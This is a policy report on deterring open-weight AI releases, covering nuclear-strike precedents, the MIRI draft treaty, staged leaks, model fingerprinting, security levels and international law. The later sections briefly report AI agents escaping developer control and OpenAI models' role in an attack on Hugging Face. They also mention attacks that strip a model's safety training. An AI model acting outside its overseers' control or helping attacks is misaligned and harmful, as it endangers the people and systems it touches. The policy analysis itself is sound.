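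*Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates about a 70% chance that China will come to expect American superintelligence to disempower it. For sabotage to follow, China would also have to decide that attacking was worth the risk and find a way to do it.

An ordinary open-weight release would not create the kind of emergency that Rendall and colleagues describe. The open models published so far trail the best closed ones by months, and everyone can use them. Officials can understand the danger from cyberattacks more easily than the danger from superintelligence, so they might act sooner, but cyberattacks give them less reason to risk a war. This limits them to the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where sabotage is least likely to stop a determined developer.

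Sabotaging foreign laboratories might also weaken the United States' case against attacks on its own. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) recommends a national strategy to deter foreign governments from stealing American weights or sabotaging American AI systems. The strategy would commit the United States to specific responses, such as sanctions, set out in a detailed internal plan and a deliberately less specific public warning. The United States could still condemn attacks on its own laboratories while attacking foreign ones, but it would find it harder to win support for sanctions against a saboteur.

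### Proposals for resilience

Some RAND researchers would rely on preparation instead of threats. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, repeats the objection that neither superpower could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He also questions whether a single moment will call for an attack, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and in some fields before others, without any country suddenly gaining complete superiority.

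He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would monitor the other's progress, keep investing so as not to fall far behind, and prepare its society for AI-related attacks and accidents. He considers this preparation the most important part because he expects a growing number of separate dangers, such as a terrorist's pathogen or an attack on critical infrastructure, and thinks great powers will deliberately cause few of them.

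If Mazarr is wrong and one laboratory makes a sudden leap, his plan could leave its rivals too little time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that a recursion makes such a leap plausible. But the dangers Mazarr describes resemble those of an open-weight release, and his preparations would help even if every attempt to prevent publication failed. For example, a hospital that can restore its systems quickly is safer whether the attacker used Kimi, GLM or a leaked American model.

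Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also emphasise resilience in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to develop defences against rivals' new AI-enabled weapons, without trying to restrict the pace of AI progress. If China did the same, American sabotage would be less effective, and the threat of it would give Chinese laboratories less reason to keep their weights private. China would have a strong incentive to protect its laboratories this way if Washington had announced that it might attack them.

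## What do strikes on nuclear programmes teach?

Military strikes have delayed some nuclear programmes, but they are a poor guide to stopping an open-weight release. Bombs can destroy a reactor or a data centre, but a finished AI model is a file that its developer can copy in minutes. The comparison is closer during training, when the developer still depends on a large data centre.

### The main cases

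A country can make material for a nuclear bomb by producing plutonium in a reactor or by enriching uranium. Enrichment usually uses centrifuges, fast-spinning machines that concentrate the isotope a bomb needs. Attackers have targeted both methods.

| Attack | Target | Effect on the programme | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1981 | Osirak research reactor, bombed by Israel | Disputed | Iraq turned to secret enrichment |
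| Syria, 2007 | Suspected reactor at al-Kibar, bombed by Israel | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it | Syria denied it was a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Iran, around 2010 | Centrifuges, damaged by the Stuxnet worm | Temporary setback | Iran replaced the machines and kept enriching |
| Iran, June 2025 | Enrichment plants and other nuclear sites, bombed by Israel and the United States | About six months, on US intelligence estimates | Iran fired missiles at a US base in Qatar and kept inspectors out of the bombed sites |
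| Iran, from February 2026 | Mainly conventional forces, with some nuclear sites | No change in the US estimate by May | Iran choked oil shipping through the Strait of Hormuz |

The longest dispute is over the Osirak raid. Many American and Israeli officials have credited it with keeping Iraq from getting nuclear weapons. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making his job easier.

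Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure* (2011). She argues that Iraq meant to use Osirak to gain know-how, not to produce plutonium for weapons, and that the attack set off a far more determined effort to build a bomb. Iraq was close to succeeding when the Gulf War interrupted that effort. According to the Duelfer Report, an American investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes, losing the reactor and failing to replace it pushed Iraq into a secret enrichment programme by the mid-1980s (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005).

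There is stronger evidence that Israel's 1981 raid on the Osirak reactor led Iraq to hide its nuclear programme than that it brought an Iraqi bomb closer. Iraq was at war with Iran for most of the 1980s and might have sought a bomb anyway. But the older view, that the raid set back Iraq's pursuit of a bomb, overstates the raid's effect, since Iraq still came close to a bomb within ten years.

Stuxnet, which the United States and Israel reportedly developed together, made Iranian centrifuges spin at damaging speeds while their operators saw normal readings. It did not stop Iran for long, and by June 2025 the country had about 441 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, a short technical step from weapons grade.

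### Iran since June 2025

Israel bombed Iranian nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States hit three of them on 22 June. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Estimates of how long they set back Iran's nuclear programme varied widely. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported that an early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put the delay at a few months. A week later the Pentagon's spokesman said one to two years, while President Trump spoke of decades (Croucher, 2026, *Iran's real fortification at Pickaxe Mountain is doubt*).

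The best later figures come from Slattery, Landay and Banco's May 2026 report for Reuters. Before the strikes, US intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. Afterwards they thought it would need nine months to a year, so the strikes had added roughly six months. Two more months of war in 2026 did not change that estimate, partly because American attacks concentrated on conventional forces. Estimates may disagree partly because they measure different things, since rebuilding three enrichment plants should take longer than making one bomb from uranium that is already highly enriched.

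That uranium is the main reason the delay was short. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, calculates that Iran's stock would be enough for ten bombs if enriched further. The agency believes that about half was in tunnels at Isfahan. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) describes regular vehicle traffic at the tunnel entrance, but the agency can no longer verify how much enriched uranium Iran has or where it is.

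The strikes also left outsiders knowing much less about the programme. Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but the bombing began that morning. Seventeen months later the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the agency's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran's own restrictions also contributed to the loss of knowledge, as it had kept inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops since 2021.

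Israeli intelligence believes that Iran moved thousands of centrifuges into tunnels at Pickaxe Mountain in the autumn of 2025 (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Iran Moved Nuclear Centrifuges into Pickaxe Mountain, Israeli Intelligence Says*, 2026). *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity* (Bermudez, 2026) reports more construction there in 2026 than in any earlier year. By early November Trump was considering another strike, this time on the mountain.

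### The wider record

The political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps studied 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. They found that peacetime strikes caused modest delays. Wartime strikes had less effect, because attackers often missed or did not know where the important sites were. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, the United States and its allies did not bomb some Iraqi facilities because they had not found them.

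Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, explain why the Israeli raids on Iraq and Syria were easier than a strike on Iran would be. Each programme was concentrated at one site and relied on foreign help, and France refused to supply Iraq after the raid on Osirak. They expected a strike on Iran to achieve less, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might be hiding others and had the experts to rebuild. They also thought a strike was less likely than press coverage suggested, since Israel and Iran had never fought a direct war. Strikes on Iran have since taken place, but the prediction that they would achieve less has held up well.

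Their research found that the strikes that worked came long before the target was close to a bomb. This is awkward for any enforcer, because an attack is hardest to justify at that stage. Braut-Hegghammer's reasoning is consistent with this finding. A country that has just begun may find rebuilding too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has a new reason to want a deterrent.

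China's AI industry is at the advanced end of that scale. It has several laboratories that can train strong models, so destroying one company's equipment would leave others able to release weights.

### A bomb programme and a file

A finished model differs from a nuclear programme in most of the ways that matter to an attacker.

| Feature | Nuclear programme | Finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Essential material | Scarce, and slow to produce | A file that anyone holding it can copy |
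| Warning | Usually years | Days between announcement and release, or none |
| Location | Large plants, though some are hidden | Any computer or drive with enough space |
| Who gains the capability | One state | Everyone who downloads the file |
| What survives a strike | Some material and expertise | The whole model, if one copy survives |

Iran's missing uranium is the closest nuclear parallel to a set of weights because it is compact and movable, but it is much easier to contain. The IAEA had verified 432.9 of the estimated 440.9 kilograms before the strikes, so it knows how much it is looking for. Iran also has to enrich the uranium further and build a weapon. A copy of a model's weights needs no further processing, and an inspector who finds one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

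Once Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 as a hosted service, a strike could have done little to stop the release of its weights. If another government had tested the model on launch day, decided that it was too dangerous to publish and been willing to use force, it would have had eleven days to find and destroy every copy before the weights came out.

Some copies would have been on the servers that ran the hosted service. Others were probably in storage, perhaps on a single drive. One suspected site was in Thailand, an American ally. If Nvidia or AMD had an early copy to prepare for the release, some of the targets would have been in the United States.

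Moonshot could also have copied the file faster than anyone could attack it. The American bombers that hit Iran in June 2025 took about 18 hours to reach their targets. In that time, Moonshot could have sent about 50 copies of K3 over one 10-gigabit connection.

An attack, or even a credible threat of one, might have led Moonshot to release K3 sooner. Iraq needed years to respond to the loss of Osirak with a secret programme, whereas Moonshot could have published the weights the same day. A developer that expects a strike has a strong reason to upload the weights first, because the strike could then no longer prevent their release. Force against a finished model is therefore counterproductive unless it comes as a complete surprise and destroys every copy.

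### Training sites

A developer is much more vulnerable before its model exists. Barnett thinks frontier training may need 10,000 or more GPUs, and a site with that many uses a great deal of electricity and cannot move. According to Finke, the fastest site so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned gigawatt site is due to take twelve. An attacker could therefore have months of warning before training began.

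Data centres are also easy to damage. In March 2026, as Iran retaliated against American and Israeli attacks, Amazon reported that drones had hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. Those attacks were part of a wider war and were not attempts to stop a model. Such damage has limits because computing work can be moved. Amazon told customers to move theirs to other regions, and a developer with enough chips elsewhere could do the same with a training run, starting from its latest saved version.

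A strike on a training site would do more harm than a cyberattack because the developer would have to replace the chips, which could take a long time for a Chinese laboratory that can no longer easily buy or rent American ones. But the attacker would face the problem Fuhrmann and Kreps identified. It would destroy a commercial building because of a model that did not exist yet and that the developer might never publish.

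### The MIRI draft agreement

The most detailed plan for using force at this early stage is a draft treaty by researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It would create a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty aims to prevent superintelligence, but its limits would also affect open-weight releases.

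The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, so the ban would cover new models of that scale. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

Countries outside the agreement would lose access to AI chips and the equipment to make them. Members could spy on them to look for secret projects. If a country, member or not, still appeared to be working towards superintelligence, the draft would allow increasingly severe responses:

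1. Members would normally begin with trade restrictions, sanctions, asset freezes and visa bans, or appeal to the UN Security Council.
2. If these failed, a member could take "Protective Actions", such as sabotaging the project by cyberattack, seizing its chips or destroying them by military force.
3. The member would have to explain publicly what it was attacking and what would end the attack, and stop once the threat was gone.
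4. Other members would agree not to retaliate, and the coalition's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, would review the action.

In an emergency, members could skip the first step and use force without the council's permission if they had "credible evidence" of a violation. The review would come afterwards. The draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is aimed at superintelligence, so a company training a large model could become a target even if it was not trying to build superintelligence.

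Leaving would offer a country little protection. It would have to give twelve months' notice and hand over or disable its large chip clusters before it left, and it could still be attacked if it later tried to build superintelligence.

These provisions are meant to stop the training run that would produce the weights, the stage at which strikes are most likely to work. They do not make publishing weights itself a ground for force. The draft would also make some published models harder to use. K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, more than the 1.28 terabytes of chip memory the draft would allow outside monitored sites. A version compressed to two bits per number would fit but lose some quality.

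Scher and colleagues argue that stating the threat of force openly makes it a better deterrent, and that listing the limits on force makes abuse less likely. The first point is sound, but the second depends on the two most powerful members accepting limits on themselves, because each could veto any decision against itself. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist.

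### Attacking a nuclear-armed country

Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with if attacked. During the Cold War, the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme but did not. China now has nuclear weapons, and its companies publish the strongest open weights.

Fear of retaliation does not always stop an attacker. Fuhrmann and Kreps, in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, found that governments will accept substantial costs if they believe a particular country's bomb would seriously threaten them. But the costs in those cases did not include nuclear retaliation by the country attacked. Iran disrupted about a fifth of the world's oil supply in 2026 even without nuclear weapons.

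This risk can easily outweigh the benefit. In the earlier example, blocking a release prevented 40 units of harm on average. If the attack also carried a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that would do 100,000 units of harm, it would add 100 units of harm on average. A government would accept that risk only if it expected the release to do far more harm than today's cyberattacks, and the developer knows this. The threat of a strike on China would therefore have a very low *q*.

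A threat against a smaller country that hosts a Chinese company's training site would be easier to believe than one against China. But the United States can usually restrict such a site through export controls, at much less cost.

The MIRI draft would avoid a confrontation between the United States and China by making both enforcers. If China joined, it could stop Moonshot with an order, and nobody would need to bomb a data centre. But the coalition would have to threaten a nuclear power if China stayed out.

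## What if the weights leak and nobody admits it?

A developer that feared punishment could release its weights in secret and claim that someone had stolen them. There is no confirmed case of this, but an enforcer would struggle to prove one, because the records of who copied the file are usually on the developer's computers. None of the known leaks appears to have led to a public penalty.

### How threats can encourage leaks

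In the earlier example, a penalty of 30 cannot deter a developer that gains 10 by releasing weights anonymously if the chance of attribution, *p*, is 0.3. The chance of punishment after attribution, *q*, would have to exceed 1.1, which is impossible.

A developer usually benefits less from a leak than from an open release, because it cannot take credit for a leaked model or charge hosts for a licence. The table shows the developer's expected net gain from each choice, assuming that a leak brings it a benefit of only 5.

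| Chance of punishment once identified (*q*) | Publish openly | Stage a leak | Keep the weights private |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 40% | −2 | 1.4 | 0 |
| 60% | −8 | −0.4 | 0 |

When *q* is 40%, the threat stops the open release, but the developer does better by staging a leak than by keeping the weights private. A moderately credible threat might therefore change only how the weights get out. To prevent both the open release and the staged leak, the enforcer has to raise *q* above 56%.

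Staged leaks would suit some releasers better than others. Moonshot earns licence fees and a reputation from its open models, and it would get neither from an anonymous leak. A state that wanted to undercut foreign companies' closed models would lose much less by hiding its role. Either would have to trust everyone involved, since one employee with proof could expose the scheme.

### Theft, insiders and mistakes

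When weights appear on a file-sharing site, an outsider may have stolen them, an employee may have acted alone, or the developer may have released them by mistake or on purpose. Incidents in 2026 make the innocent explanations easy to believe, although none of those incidents exposed a model's weights.

In March, Anthropic accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for its programming tool Claude Code. The company told Fortune (2026) that the cause was "human error, not a security breach". In April, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model using a contractor's access, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*. In October, prosecutors charged an OpenAI worker after someone found a recording device in an executive meeting room, as Carter (2026) reported in *OpenAI worker terminated after recording device found at company*.

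The Claude Code leak also led to a rumour that Anthropic had staged it as an April Fools' joke. Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) found no evidence for this and noted that Anthropic had tried to get the code removed from GitHub. That was a reasonable answer to the rumour, but takedown requests would not clear a developer suspected of disguising a deliberate release as a theft. They are easy to send and leave many copies in circulation, so a developer faking a theft would probably send them too.

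### The known leaks

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) counts at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and "arguably two", citing reports on Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model.

**LLaMA.** The leak began in early March 2023, when someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. A researcher with an official copy found that the two matched, which confirmed what the file was but not who had posted it. Meta said that some people had tried to get around its approval process for researchers, but it does not appear to have named the leaker. Its main response was the takedown notices described earlier. Some of the burden fell on researchers who respected Meta's rights. A Stanford team held back the weights of Alpaca, its fine-tuned version of LLaMA, while it discussed the matter with Meta, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. In July, Meta itself published the weights of LLaMA's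 successor.

In January 2024, a strong model called Miqu appeared on 4chan. VentureBeat reported that some users suspected the French company Mistral of leaking it deliberately, because Mistral was known for releasing models without fanfare. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access. He said the file was a compressed and watermarked copy of an old model. The Decoder reported that Mistral had built the model on Meta's Llama 2, and that it still matched or beat Mistral's best open model in most users' tests.

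Mistral may have been able to identify the customer from the watermark, but outsiders had only Mensch's word that the copy came from a customer. Mistral does not appear to have named the customer or taken anyone to court. In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion about whether to report the model, one user wrote that Mistral "seems to not care". Mensch's account is plausible, but a company that had staged the leak could have said the same thing.

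In July 2024, the weights of Llama 3.1 405B, about 820 gigabytes, appeared on Hugging Face shortly before Meta's official release, apparently by accident, according to GenAI360's *A Small Language Model Week, GPT-4 Mini, Llama-3 405B Leaked*. The leak hardly mattered because Meta was about to publish the weights anyway. A similar leak would matter a great deal if a government had just ordered the developer to cancel its release. An "accident" in the final days would give the developer what it wanted, and it could blame the many hosts and chipmakers that might already have copies.

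No developer appears to have confirmed a leak of closed frontier weights since Miqu, but an anonymous user claimed one in the autumn of 2026. The user, burner22, claimed on a Hugging Face page called *numbat* to have a partly trained Anthropic model with about 14 trillion parameters. Burner22 described 772 weight files, listed only the first, and said the rest were uploading.

The evidence was weak. The codename "numbat" had appeared in the leaked Claude Code source, so anyone who had read that code could have used it. The uploader also argued that the numbers in the files were consistent with one another, but a careful forger could have arranged that. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 announced the leak in the headline of *Anthropic 14万亿参数神级模型泄露！* (2026) but admitted in the article that nobody had independently verified the weights. The story spread shortly before Anthropic's stock-market listing,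 when even a false report of a theft could have harmed the company.

### What a fingerprint can prove

Model fingerprinting compares features of two models to judge whether one derives from the other. It uses features the models already have, whereas a watermark must be added by the developer before distributing a copy.

According to *SELF* (2025), older methods that compare weights often miss a match after someone has altered the model, or find one between unrelated models. Other methods feed the same text to both models and compare what happens inside them, but a dishonest accuser can search for text that makes unrelated models look alike. *SELF* avoids this problem by using only the weights.

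Newer methods do better. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal patterns behind models' refusals of harmful requests. Its method identified the origins of 76 modified models with high accuracy, even after fine-tuning, compression or merging with other models. It was less reliable after attacks that break a model's safety training, which is a serious weakness because people who want a dangerous model often make that change. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead compares how each model's calculations develop as it processes text. This method reliably separated related from unrelated models in several families.

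A fingerprint can more easily survive ordinary changes to a model than attacks by a thief who knows the fingerprinting method. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025) examines such attacks. An enforcer also needs something to compare the leaked file with. If the model was never public, the developer may be the only one with the original, and a foreign developer can refuse to provide it.

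Even a perfect fingerprint identifies only the model, not who released it. If a fingerprint showed that a leaked file was Moonshot's next model, Moonshot could agree and say it was stolen. Putting a different watermark in each recipient's copy would narrow the search, but a developer that controls the watermarks could publish a customer's copy and blame the customer.

### How governments attribute cyberattacks

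Governments have long had to identify attackers who deny responsibility. In three cases, the United States took between about four weeks and eight months to formally name a culprit.

| Attack | Came to light | Culprit named | American sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sony Pictures hack | 24 November 2014 | North Korea, 19 December 2014 | 2 January 2015 |
| NotPetya malware | 27 June 2017 | Russia, 15 February 2018 | 15 March 2018 |
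| SolarWinds espionage | December 2020 | Russia, 15 April 2021 | 15 April 2021 |

The European Union was slower. It imposed its first sanctions for cyberattacks, including NotPetya, in July 2020.

The British and American governments have blamed Russia for cyberattacks without waiting for the proof that a criminal court would require. British officials said that Russia's military was "almost certainly" behind NotPetya, and the White House cited intelligence agencies' "high confidence" when it blamed Russia for SolarWinds. The US Treasury generally needs only "reason to believe" that a target meets the legal grounds for sanctions, and American courts defer heavily to its judgement. A government could therefore punish a suspected disguised release without proving it beyond reasonable doubt.

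Getting even that much evidence would be harder than in most cyberattacks. Investigators usually examine the victim's systems and look for tools or servers that the same group has used before. In a staged leak, the apparent victim is the suspect and controls the systems. The developer may also have staged only one leak, so investigators would have no earlier attacks to compare it with.

IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese AI companies of using distillation to extract capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. American developers had their own records of the suspicious accounts, but no foreign government would have similar records of a copy made inside a Chinese laboratory.

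The responsible party sometimes comes forward. *AISN #78* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) recounts that OpenAI itself disclosed its models' role in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, days after Hugging Face announced the attack. But a developer that had staged a leak to avoid punishment would have a strong reason to stay silent.

Punishment can still be useful when attribution is slow, because even fast punishment cannot recover the weights. But an enforcer that names the wrong culprit punishes an innocent developer and shows the guilty one that its method of avoiding blame works.

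### Strict liability

A government could avoid having to establish who leaked the weights by penalising the developer whatever the cause, a rule called strict liability. The enforcer would only have to identify the model, so *p* would rise close to 1, and *q* would need to exceed only about one third to deter both open releases and staged leaks. Developers would also have a reason to protect their weights. If a leak were certain to bring a penalty of 30, better security that cut the yearly risk of a leak from 10% to 2% would reduce the developer's expected penalty by 2.4 a year.

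Penalizing developers whenever their weights leak would punish victims of theft, including those that no reasonable precaution could have protected. A developer that discovered a theft before the thief published the weights would also have a reason to hide it, just when a warning would be most useful. The government could reduce the penalty for developers that report leaks promptly, but a developer that staged a leak could also report it promptly.

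Strict liability would also give third parties a reason to stage leaks. A competitor could steal a rival's weights and publish them so that the government punished the rival. A hostile intelligence service could do the same to get Washington to punish an American laboratory. If someone like burner22 posted a plausible fake, the accused company might have to let officials compare the file with its most secret models to clear its name.

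A narrower rule would punish only developers whose security was poor. The closest current example is California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, although that case concerns what OpenAI's models did, and no weights leaked. The state says the company lost control of its AI agents at least 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack, according to YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026).

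This rule is fairer to victims, but it requires the government to find out what went wrong. The penalty for carelessness also has to exceed what a developer gains from a staged leak. If the penalty is 4 and the gain is 5, a developer can leave its weights badly protected, let someone take them and still benefit.

### Mandatory security levels

RAND's five security levels could provide a standard for such a rule. A developer at SL1 can stop amateurs, at SL2 opportunistic professionals, at SL3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at SL4 routine operations by the most capable states. A developer at SL5 could plausibly stop those states' top-priority operations, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

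Most developers are well short of that. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, and a speaker in FAR.AI's talk *Security* estimated that most were between SL2 and SL3. A developer that blamed a leak on a foreign intelligence service would therefore be hard to contradict.

Better security would make a laboratory's false claim of theft less believable. Suppose that each year a laboratory has a 6% chance of a theft that ends in publication and a 2% chance of staging a leak. If its weights appear, the chance that it staged the leak is 25%. If better security cuts the risk of such a theft to 1%, that chance rises to about 67%. That might be enough for some governments to impose sanctions, but about a third of the time they would be punishing a victim of theft.

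RAND suggests that protecting weights is more practical than protecting a model's design. Frontier weights take up terabytes, so copying them is easier to notice, and most staff can use a model without being able to copy its weights. Stronger protection costs money and slows research, and a company cannot reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, within a few weeks of a model proving dangerous.

Ordinary security is meant to stop thieves, but executives who want to release a model can authorise the copy themselves. To catch them, a government would have to make developers keep tamper-resistant records of every copy and send them to an outside auditor. It could impose this on its own companies, but a Chinese laboratory would be very unlikely to admit American auditors unless Beijing agreed.

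### Holding the home state responsible

An enforcer could instead hold a government responsible for any frontier weights that leak from a company on its territory. The enforcer would then need to identify only the model's country of origin. The home government can also investigate more easily than the enforcer, because it can search offices, question employees and seize records. The threat of enforcement would give it a reason to do so, and to require better security beforehand.

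A government may know nothing about a theft from a private company, and a foreign spy could leak the weights to embarrass the government. A government that expects punishment whatever it finds has little reason to share the results of an investigation. An enforcer could offer to withhold penalties if the government investigated openly and prosecuted anyone responsible, but a state that had ordered the leak could stage a convincing investigation.

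The United States and its allies would have to accept the same rule. LLaMA came from an American company and Miqu from a French one, so the U.S. and French governments would have been the first to be held responsible for a leak.

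## What does international law allow?

International law lets a government put considerable economic pressure on a foreign state or company over the release of model weights, but seldom permits damaging sabotage or force. No treaty in force appears to forbid publishing a model's weights, so a state that releases them or permits their release ordinarily breaks no international rule. This limits how other governments can respond, because several stronger responses are lawful only against a state that has already broken such a rule.

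*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden 2025) describes the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, as the first binding treaty on the risks of AI. The convention aims to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its principles are deliberately general, and none bars developers from publishing weights.

### Retorsion, countermeasures and force

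Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation to the target, such as expelling a diplomat, ending voluntary aid or refusing to trade where no treaty requires it. A government needs no legal excuse for retorsion, whatever its motive. If the United States refused visas to Moonshot's executives because the company had published Kimi K3, that would normally be retorsion.

A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful but that international law excuses because it responds to another state's breach. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the main rules in its 2001 Articles on State Responsibility. The Articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law, which binds states generally.

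In the 1970s, France stopped the airline Pan Am from switching to smaller planes in London on flights from the American west coast to Paris. The United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. An arbitral tribunal accepted the suspension in 1978, although it was somewhat harsher economically than the French measure.

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. A state may use force on another's territory only with that state's consent, with the Security Council's authority, or in self-defence.

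The ban on threats is a particular problem for deterrence. In 1996 the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, advised that threatening to use force is unlawful if using it in the same circumstances would be unlawful. A government that threatened an unlawful strike on a data centre would therefore break the law even if the threat worked and the strike never happened.

### Countermeasures come too late

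Articles 49 to 54 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility let an injured state take countermeasures only to make the responsible state end its breach and repair the harm. The measures must be temporary, proportionate to the injury and, as far as possible, reversible. They may not involve force or violate fundamental human rights. The injured state must usually first demand compliance and offer to negotiate, though it may act at once to protect its rights, for instance by temporarily freezing assets. If it is wrong about the breach, its response is unlawful.

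If a treaty banned the release of frontier weights, its members could not take countermeasures against a release until another member had breached the treaty by publishing weights, when it would be too late to stop it. A state that breaches a treaty must normally restore the situation that existed before the breach, but nobody can recall published weights. The injured states could still demand compensation, and perhaps assurances that the state would not do it again.

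Injured states could suspend some of their obligations to the releasing state until it paid compensation, but they could not do so to make an example of it, because the Articles on State Responsibility exclude punishment. In practice, the difference might be small, since a state that suspended a trade agreement to obtain $10 billion in compensation would do much the same harm as one that wanted to frighten other releasers. But the state seeking compensation would have to restore the agreement once it had been paid.

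Retorsion is more useful for deterrence because a government can threaten it before a release, carry it out afterwards and keep it in place as long as it likes.

The law is less clear on whether allies may join in. Article 54 leaves open whether states not injured by a breach can take countermeasures. Dawidowicz, in *Third-party countermeasures*, quotes James Crawford, who led the Commission's final work on the Articles, as calling the subject "extremely controversial". Jackson and Paddeu, in *Countermeasures of Others*, distinguish five kinds of cooperation: coordinated but independent action, lending officials, joint action, assistance, and acting on another state's behalf. For each, they ask whether the helper has its own right to take countermeasures. If an unlawful release led to attacks on hospitals in 30 countries, many governments could argue they had that right.

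### When is a company's release an act of its state?

Even under a treaty that bound only states, an enforcer would have to show that a government was responsible for a private company's release. States are generally not responsible for what private companies do. Article 8 of the International Law Commission's Articles on State Responsibility makes an exception when a company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

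The ICJ set a demanding test for attributing an armed group's acts to a state in *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's government, but the court held that this was not enough to attribute all their acts to the United States. Their violations of the law would have been attributable only if the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which they occurred. An international criminal tribunal later used a looser test of "overall control" for organised armed groups, but in 2007 the ICJ declined to adopt that test for state responsibility.

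Under the ICJ's test, Xi Jinping's general encouragement of open source would not make Moonshot's release an act of China, and neither would subsidies or a government shareholding on their own. An order from a Chinese ministry to publish a particular model probably would. The release might also become an act of China if the Chinese government later adopted it as its own, which would take much more than praise for a successful Chinese company. In 1980 the ICJ held Iran responsible for the continuing occupation of the US embassy in Tehran after Iran's leaders endorsed what the militants had done.

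The acts of a government laboratory are the state's own. If its director published weights against orders but in an official capacity, the release would still count as an act of the state. An employee who secretly copied the file for private reasons would probably not be acting for the state. The state would be responsible only if the release also breached one of its obligations.

### A duty to prevent harm abroad

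A state can also break the law by failing to control private activity on its territory. A government making this claim would not have to show that Beijing had directed Moonshot.

In the classic case, fumes from a Canadian metal smelter at Trail, British Columbia, damaged farms and forests in Washington state. In 1941 a tribunal held that no state may let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, if clear and convincing evidence proves the injury. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held Albania responsible after mines in its waters killed more than 40 British sailors. The court found that Albania must have known about the mines and had not warned the ships. States may not knowingly allow others to use their territory for acts that violate other states' rights.

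The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applied the duty to prevent environmental harm to climate change in July 2025, although some states had argued that the problem was too global and cumulative for the duty to apply. According to Chatham House's *The ICJ's climate ruling* (2025), the duty binds all states, whether or not they have joined the climate treaties. It requires due diligence, which means that states must take reasonable care but need not guarantee a result. According to the University of Auckland, the court called for "stringent" diligence on climate change.

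Published weights could also do diffuse harm in many countries, so the climate opinion helps the argument that a home state must control them. But weights cause harm only when someone misuses them, whereas fumes and greenhouse gases cause physical damage on their own. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only activities whose physical consequences create the risk. Under the commentary to the articles, stockpiling weapons counts because the stockpile might explode, not because someone might use the weapons. The danger from publishing weights looks more like the danger that someone will use the weapons. Even when the articles apply, they entitle affected states to consultation but not a veto.

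*Corfu Channel* may be a better precedent because it did not concern pollution. An enforcer could cite it to argue that a state must stop companies from giving hackers the means to attack other countries. But the hackers may be in another country, and publishing a model is not itself an attack. States also disagree about how far this duty of due diligence applies to cyber operations. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard it as legally binding in that area, while the United States and Britain have doubted that it is an established rule.

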